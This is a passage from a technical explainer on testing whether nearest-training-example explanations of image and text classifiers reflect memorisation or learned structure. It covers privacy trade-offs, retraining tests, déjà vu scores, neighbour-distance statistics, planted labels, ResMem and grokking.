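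An anonymised image that is good evidence about the disease may still be poor evidence about memorisation, because memorisation often depends on details that only one record has, and anonymisation should remove them. Suppose a classifier memorised one patient's X-ray by the unusual position of her pacemaker. The anonymiser might remove the pacemaker because it could identify her, and a doctor who saw only the signs of disease would conclude that the classifier had recognised those signs.

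*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, describes a method that goes further by generating fully synthetic images and discarding any that are too similar to the training data. The review cautions that image anonymisation has no proven guarantees. A synthetic image also can't be used in the basic test for memorisation, which is to retrain the network without the example, because it was never in the training set.

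Another technique, $k$-anonymity, makes each record indistinguishable from at least $k - 1$ others. Allana and colleagues report a study that applied it to counterfactual explanations, which show an example similar to the query that gets a different prediction. The technique worked only in dense parts of the dataset, and the real level of privacy wasn't proportional to $k$. Memorisation is most likely in sparse regions, because few other records there support the same label. With $k = 10$, for example, a hairless cat might be blended with its nine nearest neighbours, and the resulting image would probably show a cat with fur.

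Prototypes, a small set of examples chosen to represent each class, limit disclosure more simply. With ten real photographs for each of the three animals, the explainer could display at most 30 of the 60,000, and the engineer could ask the owners of those photographs for permission. But prototypes are normally chosen to be typical, so the hairless cat would not appear whether or not the network had memorised it. Feldman and Zhang found that typical images have memorisation scores near zero.

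### Restricting who sees the explanation

Restricting explanations to the engineers who maintain a model keeps all the evidence available to the people best able to use it, since they can look at the original records, compute influence scores and retrain the network. Patients and other outsiders then have to trust the engineers' account of what they found.

Explanations can also expose training records to staff. Allana and colleagues give the example of a developer who investigates an error and finds sensitive personal details in the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored reports as sensitive data, with encryption, limits on how long to keep them, and a log of who has read them. When a report displays a nearest training example, these safeguards need to protect both the patient who received the prediction and the patient whose record is used to explain it.

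Limiting the number of queries gives weaker protection. If each explanation shows five records, an account limited to 100 queries can still see up to 500, and an attacker can open several accounts. The limit makes it harder to collect the whole dataset, but it doesn't protect a patient whose X-ray appears in the first explanation.

A hospital could instead hide only its most unusual records, since outliers and the records of some minorities were more likely to be revealed in Shokri and colleagues' experiments. They warn that this conflict between privacy and explanation affects minorities most, because either their records are at greater risk of being revealed or they receive worse explanations. If the hospital hid the records of children with a rare condition, the next child with that condition would get an explanation based on less similar patients. The hospital would also be hiding some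 of the records its model is most likely to have memorised.

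## Tests that separate recall from generalisation

A nearest-training-example explanation is evidence about recall only when an engineer compares it with something else, such as the behaviour of a network that never trained on the displayed photograph. The table lists five comparisons and the results to expect from a network that recalls single examples and from one that has learned structure. Many results will fall between the two.

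| Test | Recall predicts | Learned structure predicts | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the neighbours | Removing one or a few changes the prediction | Only removing a large number changes it | Several networks per query |
| Compare with a reference model | The reference model loses the match or the right answer | Both models give much the same result | One network for an average, many for single photographs |
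| Compare neighbour distances | Training photographs have closer neighbours than held-out ones | The two sets of distances look alike | None |
| Plant known memories | The planted example changes predictions for similar queries, and a good explanation returns it | Predictions for similar queries stay the same | One or two networks |
| Use a task with a known rule | Neighbours share surface features of the query | Neighbours share whatever the rule depends on | One small network |

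### Removing the neighbours and retraining

The most direct test is to delete the displayed examples, retrain the classifier, and check whether the prediction changes. The removal experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many examples a typical prediction depends on. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the originally predicted label over 50 test sentences from SST, a dataset of film-review sentences.

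| Score used to choose what to remove | 50 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Euclidean | 0.028 | 0.540 |
| Cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 |

Removing the 50 nearest sentences by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 at random. The nearest 50 include the sentence that the explanation would have displayed, so the average prediction didn't depend on it. Removing the nearest 500, about 7% of the training set, lowered the original label's average probability by 0.540, to at most 0.46, so the classifier must have switched some predictions to the other label. This is roughly what we would expect if the classifier had learned structure in the data.

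Some recall could still occur without changing the average much. If one of the 50 predictions had depended entirely on a single sentence and fallen from 1 to 0, the average would have moved by only 0.02, about the standard deviation of the random baseline. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, high-influence pairs involved fewer than 9% of the test images on any dataset. An engineer looking for recall therefore has to examine predictions one at a time.

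A null result also applies only to the score used to choose the neighbours. The 50 sentences ranked highest by representer points lowered the probability by 0.114, more than four standard deviations beyond the random baseline. Some small sets of sentences evidently did matter, but they weren't the ones ranked highly by Euclidean distance.

The large drops need better controls. If half of the 6,920 sentences are positive, removing 500 positive ones takes away about a seventh of that class, while removing 500 at random takes about 250 from each class. A fairer baseline would remove 500 random sentences with the predicted label. The gradient dot product needs a further check because it ranks the same few sentences with large gradients at the top for nearly every query. Removing its top 500 may have damaged the classifier in general, which could be tested by measuring how the same removal affects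 other test sentences.

Relabelling a neighbouring training example shows more clearly than deleting it whether a classifier is looking up its answers from stored examples. However, a neural network may memorise the wrong label, and the test would then detect memorisation that the relabelling had caused.

The experiment required 800 retrained classifiers per dataset (50 test sentences × eight scores × two removal sizes), not counting the random baseline. Finding the neighbours takes much less computation, at least when the search uses distance. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that a distance search for all 1,821 SST test sentences takes about 0.2 seconds, while influence functions over the top five layers of BERT would take about six days.

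### Identifying an object from its background

In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could identify the object in a training photograph from a piece of the background. They used a reference model to estimate what the network could have worked out without training on that photograph. They mainly studied self-supervised image models, which train without labels and learn to give similar representations to different random crops of the same photograph.

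For the déjà vu test, Meehan and colleagues split ImageNet into three non-overlapping sets. They trained a target network on one set and a reference network on another, using the same method. For each photograph they tested from the target network's training set, they cut out the largest piece of background that didn't overlap the labelled object. They then found that piece's nearest neighbours in the third set, which neither network had trained on, and predicted the photograph's label by a vote among the neighbours' labels.

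Suppose the photograph shows a black swan on a lake and the background piece contains only water. Either the target or the reference network may retrieve various waterbirds if it has learned what usually floats on water. But if the target network's neighbours are mostly black swans and the reference network's aren't, the target network has probably retained something about that particular photograph.

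For VICReg, one of the self-supervised methods, the target network alone found the right label for more than 15% of the photographs after 1,000 epochs, and the reference network alone for fewer than 5%. Since the reference network had never seen these photographs, Meehan and colleagues treat its successes as chance and conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. By the same reasoning, up to a third of the photographs that only the target network got right could also be chance successes, so the test is better at estimating how many photographs were memorised than at identifying which ones.

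Some of the recovered information was more specific than a class label. ImageNet has one class for badgers, but the target network, unlike the reference network, retrieved only European badgers for some background pieces and only American badgers for others, matching the species in the original photograph.

Meehan and colleagues define the déjà vu score as the difference in accuracy between the two networks, each measured on the 20% of photographs for which its neighbours agreed most. As training went from 250 to 1,000 epochs, the score rose from under 10 percentage points to over 30. The usual check for overfitting missed most of this increase. When they trained linear classifiers on the representations, the gap between training and test accuracy changed by only a few points over the same period.

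The effect was much weaker in an ordinary classifier trained with labels, which scored 8.9, than in VICReg and a similar method called Barlow Twins, which both scored more than 30. Nearest-training-example explanations are usually used on ordinary classifiers, so the strongest results don't carry over to them, but the method can with one change. The déjà vu test takes neighbours from photographs that the network never trained on, so none of them can be the remembered one. An engineer testing an explanation could add the original training photographs to the search pool and check whether a piece of lake retrieves the swan photograph it came from under the target network but not under the reference network.

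Training a second network on separate data is often impractical for large models. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the second network with a simpler classifier that predicts the object from the background. One version was a standard image classifier, and another used only a list of the objects that a detector found in the background. On average, these simpler classifiers gave similar results to the original method. But for individual photographs, different reference models agreed only about 40% of the time on what the background alone could reveal, so whether a particular swan photograph counts as memorised can depend on the choice of reference model.

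Kokhlikyan and colleagues also point out that déjà vu memorisation differs subtly from Feldman's kind. A photograph counts as memorised in the déjà vu sense if the network does better on it than the background's usual associations would allow, and in Feldman's sense if the network would do worse on it had it been left out of training. A photograph can meet either condition without the other. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the test to models trained on images with captions. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that this version counts only objects, so it misses memorised visual patterns and spatial relationships, and that a suitable public dataset for the search may not exist.

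### Comparing distances without the self-match

If training has adjusted where the classifier places individual photographs, training photographs may lie closer to one another than held-out photographs lie to them. An engineer can check this without training another model, as long as she excludes each training photograph from the search for its own nearest neighbour. The statistics for this comparison come from research on generative models, which produce new images instead of labels.

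Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, compare the model's images with held-out real ones. For each image, they measure the distance to the nearest training image. If $B$ is the distance for a random generated image and $A$ the distance for a random held-out one, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \Pr(B > A).$$

A model that has learned the distribution perfectly has a $\Delta$ of one half. A much lower value means that the model's images are systematically too close to the training set, which Meehan and colleagues call data-copying. To estimate $\Delta$ from $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images, they count the number $U$ of pairs in which the generated image is further away, and divide by $mn$. The Mann–Whitney test then converts the count into a number of standard deviations from the expected value:

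$$Z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

For a classifier, the engineer can use training photographs in place of the generated ones. Suppose four training photographs are at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 from their nearest other training photograph, and four held-out photographs are at distances of 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 from their nearest training photograph. Pairing each training photograph with each held-out one gives 16 pairs, and the training photograph has the larger distance in 3 of them, so $\Delta$ is about 0.19. Eight photographs are too few for the formula, but with 1,000 of each and the same $\Delta$, $Z$ would be about −24.

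She should report $\Delta$ as well as $Z$, because with 10,000 photographs of each kind a $\Delta$ of 0.48 already gives a $Z$ of −4.9. The formula for $Z$ also assumes that the distances are independent. They aren't quite independent here, since two training photographs can be each other's nearest neighbour.

A single score for the whole dataset can hide copying. A generative model, the kind the test was designed for, may copy in one region and produce poor images far from the training data in another, so the two effects cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into clusters and run the test in each. On an ImageNet generator, the combined score was clearly below zero at nearly every setting they tried, meaning the generated images were too close to the training set. But they had only 50 held-out images per class, enough for just three clusters. *Data-Copying in Generative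 Models* (2023) found that even the worst cluster's score missed low rates of copying, because the opposite effects cancelled out within the cluster. The paper's own method, which examines the area around each training example separately, detected this copying. An engineer with a classifier should at least test each class separately.

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, examine a ratio for each training image:

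$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{distance from } x_i \text{ to the nearest held-out image}}{\text{distance from } x_i \text{ to the nearest generated image}}.$$

A value above 1 suggests memorisation, but they warn that the ratio is very noisy for single images because it depends on which images happen to be in the two samples. They also compared it with a memorisation score adapted from Feldman's, which measures how much including an image in the training set raises the probability the model assigns to it. The two measures were not strongly correlated on photographs of celebrities.

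For a classifier, the engineer can replace the nearest generated image with the nearest other training photograph. The training and held-out pools must be the same size, because the nearest neighbour in a larger pool is usually closer. If the representations vary in about ten dimensions, comparing 60,000 training photographs with 10,000 held-out ones would give a typical distance ratio of about $6^{1/10}$, or 1.2, even for a network that had memorised nothing.

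Neither of these papers tests a classifier, and training a classifier creates a complication that generative models don't have. When a network pulls all its training cats into a tight cluster, every one of them has very close neighbours, even an ordinary tabby whose removal from the training set would change nothing. Held-out cats may land further from the training cats. The test would then give a strongly negative $Z$ because the network does represent training photographs differently from new ones, even though most of the cats have memorisation scores near zero. A strongly negative $Z$ is therefore closer to evidence that the photographs were in the training set than to evidence that the network memorised their labels.

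A negative result doesn't rule out memorisation either. Van den Burg and Williams trained one model on MNIST slowly enough that its training and test losses showed no visible gap. But the log-probability of one digit rose from −178 when they left it out of training to −97, about average for its class, when they included it. A few such images would barely affect an average over distances. Their score needs much more computation than that average, as they used 100 models for each setting.

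### Planting memories

With most networks, nobody knows which predictions depend on recall, so an engineer can't tell whether an explanation has found the right example. She can get around this by giving some training examples wrong labels for the network to memorise. Experiments on self-influence did this to test whether a score could find the mislabelled examples. Testing an explanation also requires finding queries whose predictions the wrong labels changed.

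Suppose a researcher relabels 100 cat photographs as dogs, and for each one has a held-out photograph of the same cat taken a moment later. She trains one network with the wrong labels and another with the right ones. If the network trained with the wrong labels calls a held-out cat "dog" and the other calls it "cat", the wrong label probably caused the difference. Retraining alone changes some predictions, so she can confirm this by training a few more pairs of networks.

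The explanation should return the relabelled photograph for the changed predictions, and more often than for the unchanged ones. If it returns the photograph for 80% of the changed predictions and 75% of the unchanged ones, it is mostly finding photographs from the same series, and a match multiplies the odds of recall by only about 1.07. If the rates were 80% and 20%, a match would multiply the odds by 4.

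ResMem offers a more exact version, because part of its prediction is a lookup by construction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, first train an ordinary network. For each training example they then store the residual, which is the correct answer minus the network's probabilities. If the network gives a hairless cat a probability of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", the residual is +0.7 for "cat" and −0.7 for "dog". For a new query, the system adds a weighted average of the residuals of the $k$ nearest training examples to the network's own probabilities:

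$$f(x) = p(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{nearest } k} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-d_i/\sigma}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities, $r_i$ is the residual of example $i$, $d_i$ is its distance from the query in a hidden layer, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The weights sum to 1. The full version also includes a setting that makes the network's probabilities more or less extreme. With a small enough $k$ and $\sigma$, the system labels every training example correctly.

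Yang and colleagues designed ResMem to improve small networks. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of an eight-layer ResNet from 56.46% to 59.66%, using 53 neighbours. The neighbour lookup corrected 5.89% of the test predictions and turned another 2.70% from right to wrong. At least 8.6% of predictions therefore depended on the stored examples in a way that anyone can calculate, which makes ResMem useful for testing explanations.

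Suppose the query is a new photograph of a hairless cat, and the network alone assigns 0.35 to "cat" and 0.65 to "dog". With three neighbours, the lookup might work out as follows.

| Neighbour | Weight | Residual for "cat" | Contribution to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug, labelled "dog" | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Hairless cat, labelled "cat" | 0.40 | +0.70 | +0.28 |
| Greyhound, labelled "dog" | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.003 |

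The probability of "cat" rises to about 0.60, so the stored hairless cat changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat". But the nearest training example is the pug, which slightly lowered the probability of "cat". A distance-based explanation would show the pug, even though it searches the same representation as the system's lookup. The example most responsible for the prediction has to be both close to the query and poorly fitted by the network. A score that multiplies closeness by how poorly the network fits the example, as representer points do in a different form, should do better here.

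The engineer can also vary how much the system relies on lookup by stopping the network's training early. ResMem raised accuracy from 34.0% to 49.3% for a network trained for 128 epochs, and from 56.6% to 59.5% for one trained for 256. A good explanation should point to a stored example's contribution more often in the 128-epoch system than in the 256-epoch one. The method doesn't work with a network that already fits its training data perfectly, because all the residuals are then zero.

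An explanation method that finds planted memories may still miss natural ones. A wrong label conflicts with thousands of others and may leave unusually large gradients, while a correctly labelled hairless cat might not. ResMem stores its memories in a separate list, whereas an ordinary network's are spread through its parameters. The network inside ResMem has also trained on the stored examples, so removing one from the list doesn't remove everything the system learned from it. A method that fails these tests is a poor choice for detecting recall, but one that passes still needs testing on examples nobody planted.

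### A task whose rule is known

For arithmetic, researchers can write down the structure that a network ought to learn, which nobody can do for photographs. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. If the divisor is 113, the correct output for 60 and 103 is 50, the remainder when 163 is divided by 113.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. By the averaging rule for Feldman's score, the average memorisation score falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 while training accuracy stays at 100%.

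The task also distinguishes recall from learning the rule unusually clearly. For example, the held-out pair (20, 30) has the answer 50. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so 30 is no closer to 31 than to 100. The closest training inputs are therefore pairs that share one number with (20, 30) in the same position, such as (20, 7) or (85, 30). None of them has the answer 50, because changing only one number always changes the remainder. A lookup that copied the answer from the closest training input would get every held-out pair wrong, which is worse than guessing. A network that has learned the rule should represent (20, 30) close to pairs such as (1, 49) and (60, 103), which share no numbers with it but have the same answer.

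No published study seems to have tested directly whether a network's nearest training examples change when it starts to generalise. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) came closest in *ExPLAIND*. They extended Bell and colleagues' exact kernel formula to AdamW, the optimiser that many modern networks use, and divided each prediction into contributions from individual training examples, parameters and training steps. For a transformer trained on modular addition, the contributions reproduced all of the predictions when each step was approximated finely enough, and 74.8% of them with a coarser approximation. Their analysis found that the outer layers aligned with a representation of the numbers that the network had learned after memorising its training set. The paper uses the contributions to study how the layers develop, but an engineer could also use them to rank the training examples for each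 query, before and after the network starts to generalise, and check whether the top-ranked examples change.

Other work makes it likely that nearest neighbours change during training. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, argue that networks behave early in training like kernel machines with a nearly fixed measure of similarity. They prove that a broad class of models can't do well on modular addition in this phase without seeing at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs. In their experiments, networks left the phase only after fitting the training data. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) tracked how a network arranges its outputs on a smaller version of the task. The arrangement of held-out pairs began to change while the losses were still falling smoothly, so neighbours might reveal a change before the loss does.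 *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues more generally that a training example's influence depends on the stage of training. An example that helps a network learn "dog" early may later make it harder to tell a poodle from a terrier.

A change in the labels of last-hidden-layer neighbours would reveal little. These neighbours tend to have the same label as the network's prediction, so once the network gets held-out pairs right, their neighbours will almost inevitably have the right labels too. Distance-based self-matches couldn't change at all. It would be more informative to see whether neighbours in earlier layers changed first, or whether influence scores spread from a few training pairs to many. The engineer should also keep mirrored pairs such as (20, 30) and (30, 20) on the same side of the split. Otherwise a network could answer many held-out pairs correctly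 by learning only that order doesn't matter.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a similar test on language, using a known shortcut. Classifiers often assume that one sentence implies another when the two share many words. They took sentence pairs that their classifier had mislabelled this way and measured the word overlap in the training pairs that each score ranked first. The average overlap was 0.56 for Euclidean distance and 0.40 for random training pairs. It was 0.39 with a sentence encoder that hadn't been trained on the task, so the result depended on what the classifier had learned. Neighbours can therefore hint at a pattern shared by many examples, even a misleading one. However, an engineer who saw only one of these training pairs might have concluded that the classifier had memorised it.

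### A protocol for one image classifier

Suppose an engineer wants to test the network trained on 60,000 animal photographs. She has two new photographs that it labels "cat". The first is the windowsill cat, whose nearest training example is the sofa cat. The second shows a hairless cat, and its nearest training example is the only hairless cat in the training set. She starts with the tests that need no training.

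1. She inspects the ten nearest training photographs for each query, using both the network's last hidden layer and a general-purpose image encoder. She groups any near-copies together for the later steps.
2. She repeats the search with raw pixels and with an untrained copy of the network. If the same photograph comes first each time, its appearance is enough to explain the match.
3. She compares neighbour distances for training and held-out photographs within each class, leaving out self-matches. A large difference tells her that the network treats its training photographs differently, but not which ones it has memorised.
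4. She trains one network with 100 wrong labels and uses the original as its reference, adding a few more pairs of networks if many unrelated predictions also change. If her explanation can't find the planted photographs behind the changed predictions, she tries another score before going on.
5. She trains 100 networks on random halves of the data, following Feldman and Zhang's method. The standard error of each memorisation or influence estimate is then at most about 0.1.
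6. For the queries that still look doubtful, she retrains on the full dataset without the displayed photograph and its copies. As a control, she removes the same number of random photographs with the same label. Ten networks of each kind keep the standard error below about 0.23.

Suppose the first two steps find no near-copies, and the untrained network returns different photographs for both queries. In the fifth step, 99% of the networks label the windowsill cat correctly whether or not they trained on the sofa cat. The new hairless cat is labelled correctly by 86% of the networks that trained on the old photograph and 40% of those that did not. This difference of 46 percentage points is more than four standard errors, but these networks trained on only 30,000 photographs and may depend more on single examples than the original network does.

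She therefore carries out the sixth step for the hairless cat. Four of the ten networks trained on everything except the old photograph label the new one correctly, compared with nine of the ten controls. This difference of 0.5 agrees with the estimate from the random halves. She can now report that the sofa cat only resembled the new cat, while including the old hairless cat changed the label from wrong to right in roughly half of the training runs.
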